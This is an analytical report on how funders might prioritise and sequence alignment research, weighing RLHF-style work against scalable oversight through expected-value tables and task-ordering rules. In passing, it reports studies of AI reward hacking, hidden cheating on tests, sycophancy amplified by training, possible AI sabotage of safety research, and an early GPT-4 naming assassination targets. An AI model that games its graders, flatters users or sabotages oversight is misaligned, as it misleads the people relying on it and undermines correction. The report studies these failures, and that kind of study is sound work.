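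Carlsmith replies that worries like these apply just as much to research on making AI more capable, so they should slow that research down as well. This is a good reply about honest mistakes in ordinary science, but it is less convincing about safety, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, because other fields can correct a wrong judgement later. Physicists believed in the aether for decades before giving it up, and no one died because of the mistake. If developers wrongly conclude that a very capable AI is safe, they may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

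Gradual trust has a similar weakness, since each generation of AI helps to decide whether the next is safe. If each decision has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that five are all right is 77%. Carlsmith accepts that the plan could fail in this and other ways, including through AI deliberately sabotaging the research, and he thinks that slowing down AI development would remain extremely important even if the plan worked.

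An evaluator can quantify the disagreement by splitting B into two parts. Suppose one part is testable and has a 50% chance of being solved, the other depends on judgement and has a 20% chance, and the two are independent. Then b is 10%. If AI raises the testable part to 90% and the other stays at 20%, b rises to 18%, and it can't exceed 20% however good AI gets at experiments. But if Carlsmith is right that better experiments lead to better judgement, and the second part rises to 40%, b becomes 36%. So the recent successes of automated research would raise an evaluator's estimate of b by about 8 points if they reject his argument and 26 if they accept it.

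### Turning the estimate into a range

The 22% from the table of deadlines still needs a correction for shared difficulty. If B is nine times as likely to be solved in an easy world as in a hard one, the two worlds are equally likely, and work on A makes a difference twice as often in the hard world, the 22% falls to about 16%.

That 16% is an average over several quite different possibilities, which are more useful listed separately. The table does this with invented weights and the payoffs from the earlier examples, where A is worth 100 if B is available and a whole solution to A costs 5. The last two columns give the net value per whole solution if A alone does harm of 10 or 30.

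| What turns out to be true | Weight | b | Net value, harm of 10 | Net value, harm of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight methods that work on known answers mostly fail elsewhere | 40% | 5% | −9.5 | −28.5 |
| They carry over, but AI can do little of the remaining research | 35% | 15% | +1.5 | −15.5 |
| They carry over, and AI research also improves people's judgement | 25% | 35% | +23.5 | +10.5 |
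| Weighted average | | 16% | +2.6 | −14.2 |

If A alone does harm of 10, the project is worth funding, even though its net value is negative in the most likely row. An evaluator who used only the most likely value of b would reject it. A decision that has to be made today depends only on the average value of b, because net value rises linearly with b.

The spread matters if the evaluator can learn more before deciding. Someone who knew which row was true would skip the project in the top row, which would save 3.8 on average, more than the 2.6 the project is worth without that knowledge. With a harm of 30, the same knowledge would be worth about 2.6, because it would reveal the one case in four where a project that looks bad is good. Testing oversight on finished research projects, with non-experts as the judges, wouldn't fully settle which row is true, but it could shift a lot of probability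 from one row to another.

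## Checking whether a partial solution does harm

In the last table, work on A was worth funding if solving A alone did harm of 10, but not if it did harm of 30. So an evaluator has to judge how solving A without B could leave the world worse off than solving neither, and by how much.

In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, written for governments and foundations that fund alignment research, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four ways this research can backfire. It can speed up AI more than it speeds up safeguards. It can make people wrongly confident that AI is safe, or make a system just safe enough for its developer to release. It can also make AI more useful to someone who wants to do harm. They still expect alignment research to be very beneficial overall if funders take precautions.

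These harms enter the calculation in different places. False confidence mostly disappears if somebody solves B and people can check what AI does, so it belongs in d, the harm done by A alone. Faster AI development happens whether or not anyone solves B, and it can happen even if the project never solves A, because half-finished methods can still improve products. So it counts as a harm of doing the work itself, and it also lowers b by leaving less time to solve B.

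### Faster AI development

Alignment research can speed up AI in several ways. Companies earn more from AI that does what customers want, and can spend the money on training the next model. Better AI also helps engineers build its successor. Sometimes an insight from alignment research directly helps make AI more capable. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who extended how much text a model can handle at once and said the work "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability. Warnings about AI's risks can also speed up AI, since Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all began partly because their founders worried about those risks.

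People have argued most about RLHF. In early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in an online post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less famous GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft.

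| Question | Habryka | Christiano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did ChatGPT succeed? | Mostly RLHF | A free chat window and a better underlying model; training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well |
| Would others have developed RLHF soon? | Probably not; only Anthropic, with many former OpenAI staff, had its own system | Yes, once it mattered commercially |
| How much sooner will very capable AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | 8 to 16 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
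| Is it better to hold back such work? | Yes; ChatGPT also drew in less careful companies | No; people would underestimate AI for longer, then catch up more abruptly |

Christiano initially called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Adding $10 billion to that total is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. But Habryka thought the $10 billion was aimed much more directly at building very capable AI than most AI spending, so he expected it to have a larger effect on when such AI arrives.

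Christiano's guess of "a few days" was about his own part in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that this work had put him among the 100 people who sped up AI most, but not the top 10. Habryka's figure of 16 weeks is for the release of a product, so the two are not directly comparable.

We can put these delays in the same units as the earlier examples. Suppose an extra year raises B's chance of being solved by 5 percentage points, and solving B is worth 100. Losing a week then lowers the expected value by about 0.1, losing four days by 0.05, and losing 16 weeks by 1.5. The lie detector project was worth 0.48 before costs. It would still be worth doing if it brought dangerous AI forward by a few days, but not if it did so by eight weeks.

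Habryka also complained that people defended RLHF research inconsistently, calling it important because it might not happen otherwise and harmless because somebody would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would happen eventually. That is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If the early work brought RLHF forward by a year, an evaluator should count both a year of better alignment research and a year of more profitable AI.

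Later evidence hasn't settled how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, Sydney, which was hostile to some users. Habryka took it as a test of what happens without RLHF, and concluded that such a product wasn't commercially viable. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was a guess, and another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney's hostility may have come from bad training rather than a lack of RLHF.

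The evidence that ChatGPT started a race is stronger. Guest and colleagues mention reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release. The fact that all the leading labs now use RLHF is harder to interpret. Christiano would expect this because the method was always going to be useful, and Habryka would expect it because ChatGPT had shown everyone that the method was worth using. Much of today's training also relies on rewards that a computer can check, which makes it harder to credit RLHF with the progress since ChatGPT. A cautious evaluator could reasonably estimate that the early research sped up AI progress by anything from a few days to a few weeks.

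### False confidence

Critics also argue that RLHF hides problems, because it removes the visible symptoms that might have warned people and leaves the failures that raters miss.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or under a deliberately weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He thought RLHF made such experiments more realistic, because without it researchers would be busy with cruder failures. He also doubted that leaving shallow problems unfixed would force companies to find a deep solution. He expected them to use RLHF later, or some other quick fix.

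Findings from 2025 and 2026 support him on the research. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, deliberately trained open models on programming tasks whose tests had loopholes. In some runs they described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway, because cheating earned the reward. The researchers could then check whether the models behaved worse elsewhere. Among the runs in which models learned to cheat, the rate at which they framed a colleague in one evaluation ranged from 0% to 71%. So cheating was easy to produce, but its wider effects were inconsistent. The reward came from automatic tests instead of human ratings, but the problem of a flawed reward is the same.

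Failures can still be hard to see. Golechha and colleagues sometimes penalized models for drifting too far from the original model, a common safeguard in this kind of training. With a stronger penalty, the models more often reasoned towards an honest solution and then cheated without mentioning it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flawed tests. This version scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in a version that hadn't learned to cheat.

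Sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is a more direct test of the charge because raters may like being agreed with. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies had a higher average score.

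Shapira and colleagues also worked out how training amplifies this. In an idealised version of RLHF, a reply with reward r becomes more common in proportion to

exp(β × r)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the formula gives agreeing replies a weight of 1.5 and corrections a weight of 1. After training, the model agrees (0.2 × 1.5) / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 27% of the time. Doubling β squares the weights and raises this to 36%. A model that never agreed with the mistake in the first place would be unaffected, because training would have nothing to amplify.

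On questions where corrections scored higher, optimizing harder for reward made the model more truthful. RLHF therefore fixes some mistakes while making others worse, and the user who needs correcting may not notice which has happened. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when the model agrees with a false belief. But developers would need to detect such agreement reliably during training, which on hard questions is again the problem of oversight.

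The best evidence that good test results can mislead comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). Thaman gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as copying the answers from a file the grader had left accessible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, so a developer who tested them only on those would have found no cheating. On harder versions with the same shortcuts, they cheated 1.8% and 1.2% of the time. Either increase alone could be due to chance, but cheating rose in all 13 models. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps on the harder tasks, up from 12, and Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while honest work stays manageable.

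Someone who has used a chatbot safely for months could also easily trust it too much. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports no violations in ordinary chatbot settings, but many in stress tests that combined ambiguous instructions, pressure to be useful and the power to act.

A partial fix can also change which failures remain. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), researchers gave eight models a policy on cheating and a channel for reporting problems. Cheating fell from 23.6% to 5.3%. Tampering cases fell from 35 to 15, but their share of the cheating rose from 41% to 79%. The fix reduced harm, provided nobody assumes that the remaining cheating is as mild as the average case was before.

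Researchers can still find cheating by current AI if they look for it. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber-security tasks without prompting them to cheat. All five took banned shortcuts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when asked afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time. Christiano is therefore largely right that RLHF doesn't prevent people from studying failures, but the critics have a good point about everyone who relies on a polished product without doing such tests.

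Guest and colleagues even suggest that the world may be better off because Microsoft didn't use RLHF to make Sydney better behaved. Sydney did little damage and made many people aware of alignment problems, whereas a polite version might have reassured them about future systems that RLHF couldn't control. Their remedies have much smaller downsides than leaving AI badly behaved. Researchers can say plainly whether they expect a method to work on more capable AI, outside auditors can test systems before release, and developers can keep the ability to withdraw a system after release.

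### Safe enough for the developer

A partial solution can do harm even if everybody knows exactly how safe the system is, because a developer receives much of the profit from an AI system but bears only part of the damage if it causes a catastrophe. Nobody releases a very unsafe system, and releasing a very safe one is fine. In between, the developer gains from releasing the system but society loses. Guest and colleagues call this range a dangerous valley, and a partial solution can move a very unsafe system into it.

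Suppose a release would bring the developer 20 and society as a whole 30. A catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and society 1,000.

| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | −5 | −220 |
| 15% | +5 | −120 |
| 2% | +18 | +10 |

The developer will release the system if the risk is below 20%, but society benefits only if the risk is below 3%. Safety research that reduces the risk from 25% to 15% therefore causes a release that leaves society worse off by 120. Research that reduces the risk to 2% makes everyone better off.

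Solving only the risks that leaders can see can do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, divides safety problems by whether company leaders and governments can understand them. He argues that leaders are unlikely to release AI while a problem they understand is unsolved, but may release it despite a problem they don't understand. Solving the problems they understand therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the others. Suppose a system has a 25% risk that leaders can see and a separate 10% risk that they can't. Once the first is removed, the system looks safe to them, but in this example releasing it would still harm society.

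In this report's terms, A is a problem that leaders understand and B is one they don't. Dai concludes that making more problems understandable is the most valuable work, and that solving the ones leaders already understand may do net harm.

The main reply is that companies release AI with obvious unsolved problems anyway. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If the developer in the example would have released the system at a 25% risk, the research reduces society's expected loss from 220 to 120. The research is worth doing if the chance that the developer would have released the system regardless is above about 55%.

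Another commenter distrusted any argument that an improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly, and suggested fixing the response instead. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, because more capable AI also does most of its damage when people release it too soon or fail to secure it. Both are right. A government that licensed risky systems could hold developers to a limit closer to society's 3%, but until such a limit exists, a funder has to consider what developers will do without one.

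Dai's argument is also harder to apply when problems depend on each other. Christiano could reply that work on aligning current models, a problem leaders understand, builds the knowledge needed for scalable oversight, which fewer leaders understand. Dai acknowledges this reply but questions how much scalable oversight depends on that work, and whether it would be safer to work on problems leaders understand even less. Other commenters worried that his advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to obscure ones that had been neglected for good reason.

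### Nearly right goals, or the wrong people's

Some people worry that an AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one that ignores people completely. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define suffering risks as outcomes that bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They consider these about as serious and as likely as human extinction, and think superintelligent AI could either cause or help prevent them.

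An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to fill the universe with beings that suffer. An AI built around human values would have some concept of suffering, and a mistake could turn "minimise suffering" into "maximise suffering". Something similar happened on a small scale in an early OpenAI experiment with GPT-2, when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward and the model learned to write the kind of text that raters had been told to mark lowest. An AI that cared about suffering might also give a hostile AI a reason to threaten to cause it.

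A defender of alignment research compared the problem to throwing darts. The bullseye is very good, some other parts of the board are very bad, and missing the board scores zero. Better aim could do harm if most throws would otherwise miss the board. But he thought developers would hit the board anyway, because they will try to give AI human-like ideas whatever alignment researchers do, so better aim should help. His critic wasn't convinced that, even if developers would hit the board anyway, getting closer to the bullseye would reduce the worst outcomes.

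The table shows why the starting point matters. It uses invented values: 100 for the right goals, 0 for extinction without lasting suffering, and −1,000 for a damaging near miss.

| Situation | Right goals | Unrelated goals | Damaging near miss | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near misses start out rare | 10% | 88% | 2% | −10 |
| After alignment research | 30% | 65% | 5% | −20 |
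| Near misses start out common | 10% | 80% | 10% | −90 |
| After alignment research | 30% | 65% | 5% | −20 |

The same research triples the chance of the right goals in both cases, but it is harmful in the first and very helpful in the second. Nobody has good estimates for these probabilities, and the critic thought this made it hard to say whether a lot of alignment work helps or hurts. The defender replied that some work, such as planning for reversed signs and random computer errors, reduces a known danger, and there is no comparably strong reason to expect it to do harm. That seems right, so a funder who takes near misses seriously can pay for protection against them without giving up on alignment.

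Even an AI that follows its instructions perfectly can do damage if the instructions are bad. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government that uses well-aligned AI for surveillance. They also describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, and it named targets and gave reasons. OpenAI never planned to release that version. In these cases, the unsolved problem B is how to keep powerful AI away from people who would misuse it, or how to train it to refuse their requests.

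*The moral blind spot in AI governance* extends this concern to ordinary people and argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could preserve and amplify the flaws in those values, locking in suffering they overlook. If so, no amount of technical progress on A would remove the harm, and B would have to include better values or ways to correct flawed ones later.

### What to do when harm is likely

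An evaluator who expects A alone to do serious harm has four main alternatives to going ahead as planned.

Avoiding A gives up whatever it would have achieved if somebody solved B. In the earlier example where b was 16% and A alone did harm of 30, avoiding A saves 14.2 per whole solution on average, but gives up a gain of 100 in the 16% of cases where B arrives. Avoiding A also prevents little harm if others will soon do A anyway. One critic of Dai's argument thought that fear of speeding up AI had mostly discouraged cautious researchers from trying new alignment ideas, while the people building AI ignored it. A programme can be very hard to stop once people's salaries depend on it, especially if outsiders can't judge the work. This counts against continuing when in doubt, which some people favour because they think a programme is easier to stop than to start.

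Solving B first removes most of the harm that comes from having A alone, but it delays A. If each problem takes four years and the deadline is six years away, people who solve B first won't finish A in time. They may also miss what early work on A would have taught them about B.

A more limited option is to do only the parts of A that help people learn about B. For example, a team could test a weak overseer on a small model and stop before building anything a company could sell. This gives up the practical benefits of A, and the lessons may not carry over to larger systems. Golechha and colleagues didn't get consistent misbehaviour even after copying much of an Anthropic experiment that had produced it, partly because they couldn't know every detail of Anthropic's training. Thaman's results suggest that an experiment with easy tasks could also miss the failures that matter.

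Finally, a team can do the work but delay or restrict the release of the results. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people building safeguards, although they think this will often be inappropriate because it makes research harder to check and build on. Thaman plans a modest restriction, releasing most of the benchmark but requiring an agreement for access to some of the hidden tests and grading code.

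Suppose restricting release cuts the harm in the earlier example from 30 to 10. The net value rises from −14.2 to +2.6, so the project becomes worth funding. But if the restriction also reduces the benefit by a fifth, because fewer people can find mistakes or use the results to solve B, the net value falls to −0.6. Restricting release also doesn't reduce false confidence inside the company that has the results.

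## Deciding which problem to work on first, or both at once

Solving B first prevents most of the harm that A could do alone, but a team that could work on either problem also has to consider the effort involved. Suppose the payoff needs both solutions. A would take 6 person-years with an 80% chance of success, and B would take 4 person-years with a 30% chance. If the team stops when its first attempt fails, starting with A takes 9.2 person-years on average, compared with 5.8 for starting with B.

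### The cheaper order

If the team fails at the first problem, it can stop, because the other solution would be worth nothing. A team that starts with B always spends 4 person-years, and spends another 6 only in the 30% of cases where B works, so it should expect to spend 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8 person-years. Starting with A would take an expected 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2 person-years.

The chance of solving both problems is 24% in either order. If solving both is worth 30 person-years of work, the programme's expected value is 7.2 person-years before subtracting the work it requires. The programme is therefore worth doing if the team starts with B, but not if it starts with A.

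To get a general rule, let the two tasks cost c₁ and c₂ and have success probabilities p₁ and p₂. Doing task 1 first is cheaper if

c₁ + p₁ × c₂ < c₂ + p₂ × c₁

Collecting the terms in c₁ on one side and those in c₂ on the other gives c₁ × (1 − p₂) < c₂ × (1 − p₁). Dividing both sides by c₁ × c₂ gives

(1 − p₁) / c₁ > (1 − p₂) / c₂

So the team should start with the task that has the higher ratio of failure probability to person-years required. The ratio is 0.7/4 = 0.175 for B and 0.2/6 = 0.033 for A. The task less likely to succeed doesn't always come first, however. If A took only 1 person-year, its ratio would be 0.2, and starting with A would take slightly less work on average, at 4.2 person-years against 4.3.

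The rule also works for longer lists. Swapping two neighbouring tasks doesn't change the expected effort spent on the tasks before or after them, so if a task with a lower ratio comes directly before one with a higher ratio, swapping them reduces the total. Suppose the payoff also needs a third solution, which takes 2 person-years and has a 50% chance of success. Its ratio is 0.25, so it goes first, followed by B and then A, for an expected total of 4.9 person-years. The opposite order takes an expected 9.7.

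This rule comes from factory inspection, where it is known as least-cost testing. According to Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972), Price stated the problem in 1959 for products that have to pass several tests. Price's method calculated the cost of every possible order, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten tests. Mitten then proved that sorting by the ratio was enough. Reller (1987), in *Reliability Diagnostic Strategies for Series Systems Under Imperfect Testing*, found the same ratio in one study after another on how to find the broken part of a machine.

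In *Managing the Entrepreneur's Miracle Budget*, Gans (2026) similarly advises people starting companies to begin with cheap tests that are likely to kill the venture. Gans also finds that the total uncertainty a venture can carry grows only with the logarithm of its payoff-to-cost ratio. Multiplying the payoff by ten therefore offsets only about three more requirements that each have a 50% chance of being met. So a plan that needs many things to go right can be a bad bet even for a funder who thinks the stakes of alignment are enormous.

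Researchers often get more than one try at a problem. Grieshop describes an extension for this case by Miller, who studied army recruits allowed to retake parts of basic training. The ratio becomes the chance that every attempt fails, divided by the expected effort. If the team can try B twice, with each attempt taking 4 person-years and having a 30% chance of success, both attempts fail 49% of the time and the expected effort is 4 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.8 person-years. B's ratio falls to 0.072, which is still more than twice A's.

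### Finding out sooner

The calculation so far assumes that the team learns whether a task has failed only after doing all the work on it. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt drops this assumption. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, and would then hit an obstacle in the hard part that made the earlier work useless.

In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If failure shows only at the end of a task, doing the easy task first saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, while doing the hard one first saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should go first.

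Now suppose failure can show at any moment, with the same chance in each minute that the work continues. A task that takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p then has a failure rate of

−ln(p) / t

per minute, where ln is the natural logarithm. The rate is about 0.0035 for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task should now go first.

The order reverses because a task that is likely to fail will probably end early. The hard task now takes 157 minutes on average instead of 240, while the easy one still takes about 28. Dividing each task's chance of failure by its average time gives the two rates above, so this is the same rule with a better estimate of time. The order also reverses in the example where A takes only 1 person-year. If failures can appear at any moment, the work takes 2.6 person-years starting with B and 2.8 starting with A.

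Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice. His more useful advice is to divide up each task: "De-risk all components (to the extent feasible), then execute." For instance, someone who needs a large dataset can look through a few thousand examples before building it.

Suppose the first half person-year of work on each problem can be a quick test that exposes many of the failures. Solving both problems still takes 10 person-years in total, and the chance of doing so is still 24%.

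| Step, in the best order | Cost | Chance of passing | Chance of getting this far | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick test of B | 0.5 | 40% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Quick test of A | 0.5 | 90% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Rest of B | 3.5 | 75% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Rest of A | 5.5 | 89% | 27% | 1.5 |

The expected effort falls from 5.8 person-years to 3.4. The quick test of A comes before the rest of B, even though B is the riskier problem, because the test takes so little work.

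A quick test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the test of B comes out negative in one in five of the cases where B is solvable. The chance of solving both problems then drops from 24% to 19%, and if the joint payoff is worth more than about 60 person-years, the loss outweighs the work the quick tests save. Research tests can go wrong this way because, as Steinhardt points out, a failed experiment may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. For example, a debate experiment that fails because the critic writes long objections doesn't rule out debate. Steinhardt wants a solid argument for why an approach can't work before he drops it, and he doesn't count loss of enthusiasm as one.

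### When the rule needs changing

The basic rule applies when one team with no deadline is working on independent problems that have no value unless all of them are solved. Real programmes rarely meet all these conditions, though some departures matter more than others.

The choice of order depends heavily on what A is worth without B. In the example, A takes 6 person-years and has an 80% chance of success, so it is worth doing alone if its stand-alone payoff is above 7.5 person-years. The team would then do A even after failing at B, so starting with B would save no work. Reward modelling for today's products may well be such a case. If A does harm without B, the case for starting with B is stronger. A team that starts with A has a 56% chance of solving A but not B, so if that outcome does harm worth 10 person-years, starting with A adds an expected loss of 5.6 person-years.

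With only two tasks, the rule gives the right order even if A and B share difficulties and so aren't independent, because the expected cost depends on the first task's chance of success but not on how the two are linked. That link does affect the chance of solving both, and with three or more tasks it can change the order. The rule also needs adjusting if work on A makes B easier, as work on RLHF may have done for scalable oversight.

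The time estimates should be for the actual team. If its members are experts in reward modelling and would take twice as long as others on oversight, B would take them 8 person-years. Its ratio would then be 0.088, so they should still start with B, although they might do better to hire someone.

Sometimes one task has to come before another. If the team must spend a person-year on software before it can begin B, and the software is certain to work, the software alone has a ratio of zero and would go last. But the software and B together cost 5 person-years and have a ratio of 0.14, so the pair should go ahead of A. *Stochastic scheduling in an in-forest* (2008) gives an efficient way to find the best order when each task is directly required for at most one other.

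There may also be several ways to solve B. *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, by Coolen, Wei and colleagues, studies projects made of modules, where any one of a module's tasks can complete it and the payoff requires every module. Whether a fallback is worth trying depends on what the team has already solved. Suppose the first approach to B has failed, and a second would take 5 person-years and have a 20% chance of working. If the team has already solved A, the second approach is worth trying when the joint payoff is worth more than 25 person-years. If the team still has to solve A, the payoff must be worth more than about 39. So if the payoff is worth 30 person-years, the team should try the second approach only if it has already solved A.

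### Working on both at once

A team with unlimited time gains nothing by working on both problems at once. Leus and De Reyck (2008), in *Ordonnancement de projets avec échec des activités*, state this as a theorem for projects in which every task has to succeed. With no deadline and no penalty for a late payoff, doing the tasks one at a time in some order is always at least as good as any schedule that overlaps them, because if one task fails, the team can avoid the cost of those that remain.

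Suppose that A takes 3 years and B takes 4, and that the deadline has a 90% chance of being at least 4 years away and a 60% chance of being at least 7. Working on B and then A takes 7 years, so the chance of solving both in time is 60% of 24%, or 14.4%. Doing both at once takes 4 years and raises the chance to 21.6%. But a team that works on both problems until they are finished uses 10 person-years, 4.2 more than the sequence uses on average. Dividing 4.2 by the extra 7.2 percentage points gives about 58, so working in parallel is better if the joint payoff is worth more than about 58 person-years.

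| Plan | Expected cost | Years needed | Chance of solving both in time | Net value if the payoff is 50 | Net value if the payoff is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, then A | 5.8 | 7 | 14.4% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Both at once | 10 | 4 | 21.6% | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| Quick test of B, then both at once | 4.3 | 4 | 21.6% | 6.5 | 17.3 |

The last plan uses the quick test of B described earlier, which takes one person half a year. It takes less work than the sequence and finishes as soon as the parallel plan, because A takes a year less than B and can start up to a year late without delaying the end. There is a 60% chance that the quick test fails, in which case the team never starts A.

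Leus and De Reyck found a similar pattern in a biotech company's real drug-development project, which had about a 16% chance of success. Doing the tasks one at a time gave the project an expected value of about £10 million. Running them in parallel as far as the required order allowed raised this to £13 million, and the best mixture of the two raised it to £16 million. The project had no sharp deadline, but the calculation reduced the value of money by 1% per month of delay. A constant 1% monthly chance that the AI deadline arrives would reduce the expected payoff from late alignment research in nearly the same way.

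Finding the best mixture is hard for large projects. De Reyck and Leus (2008) prove in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. A team with two problems and a few quick tests can compare the plans by hand.

### Testing A with a stand-in for B

The quick test of A may be hard to run before B exists. Steinhardt suggests building a prototype with a "cheating" version of the missing part, such as one that looks up the right answers. The prototype shows the best that the rest of the system could do. If it still performs poorly, the team has found the problem without building the missing part.

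The 2017 experiment did this by using a program in place of the human judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) did it on a much larger scale for language models. The researchers wanted to measure how hard developers could train against a reward model before its mistakes outweighed the gains, but this would have required far too many human ratings. So they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

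They did the optimising in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In both, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept going up. For best-of-n, the change in the gold score followed the formula

d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's original behaviour. α measures how fast the true score improves at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's mistakes offset that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would reduce the gain to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction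 for 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning has β × log d in place of β × d.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model trained on. If longer answers were better in all its training examples, for instance, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's score were the true score plus an equal amount of random noise, about half of any improvement in its score would be real, so the true score would keep rising, only more slowly.

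A penalty for moving too far from the original model did little, having the same effect as stopping the training early. Larger reward models and more data helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting fresh judgements during training should raise the final score by the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles, up to some limit.

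Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Others reduced the problem, but didn't eliminate it, by combining several reward models. The most recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to measure how much more data helps. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. The pattern still held, though a little less tightly, when Aouad and colleagues made the gold model's choices noisy, which changed about a third of the labels.

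The main lesson for someone deciding about A is that reward models go wrong under heavy optimisation even when the judge is perfect. If this finding lowers A's chance of success from 80% to 50%, the team should still start with B, but the joint payoff needed to justify the programme, ignoring the deadline, rises from 24 to 39 person-years' worth. The slow growth found by Aouad and colleagues also suggests that buying more judgements of the same kind would be an expensive way to raise A's chance again.

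The stand-in leaves out the problems that make B hard. Real raters sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, as with the robot hand that seemed to grasp the object. The gold model's preferences can't be wrong in this way, because they are defined as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Adding random noise, as Aouad and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce such mistakes, because raters often share them. The gold model and its imitators are also both reward models and may share biases, so the results may look better or worse than they would with people. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

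Gao and colleagues also warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are. The language models they optimised had at most 6 billion parameters. By 2026, frontier models reasoned about how their graders would score them, so developers can't safely rely on the 2022 curves to decide how far to train such models.

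Steinhardt advises against cheating on the part of a project that is its main source of uncertainty. In the example, that part is B, and using a perfect stand-in for B would give no reason to revise its 30% chance of success. The quick test of B therefore needs real people as judges, as in the test with non-experts that Bowkis and colleagues suggest.

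## Deciding whether to wait for others to solve the other problem

Many groups can't start with B. A team of reward-modelling specialists may have nobody who can run a debate experiment, so it can only choose between working on A now and doing something else until it sees how others progress on B. Waiting avoids wasted work on A if B turns out to be hopeless, but it loses the payoff if somebody solves B too late for the team to finish A.

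### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists analyzed this kind of choice for land in the 1970s. The classic paper is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates its model simply. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, but development is permanent. The value of each use in the second period is unknown until that period begins.

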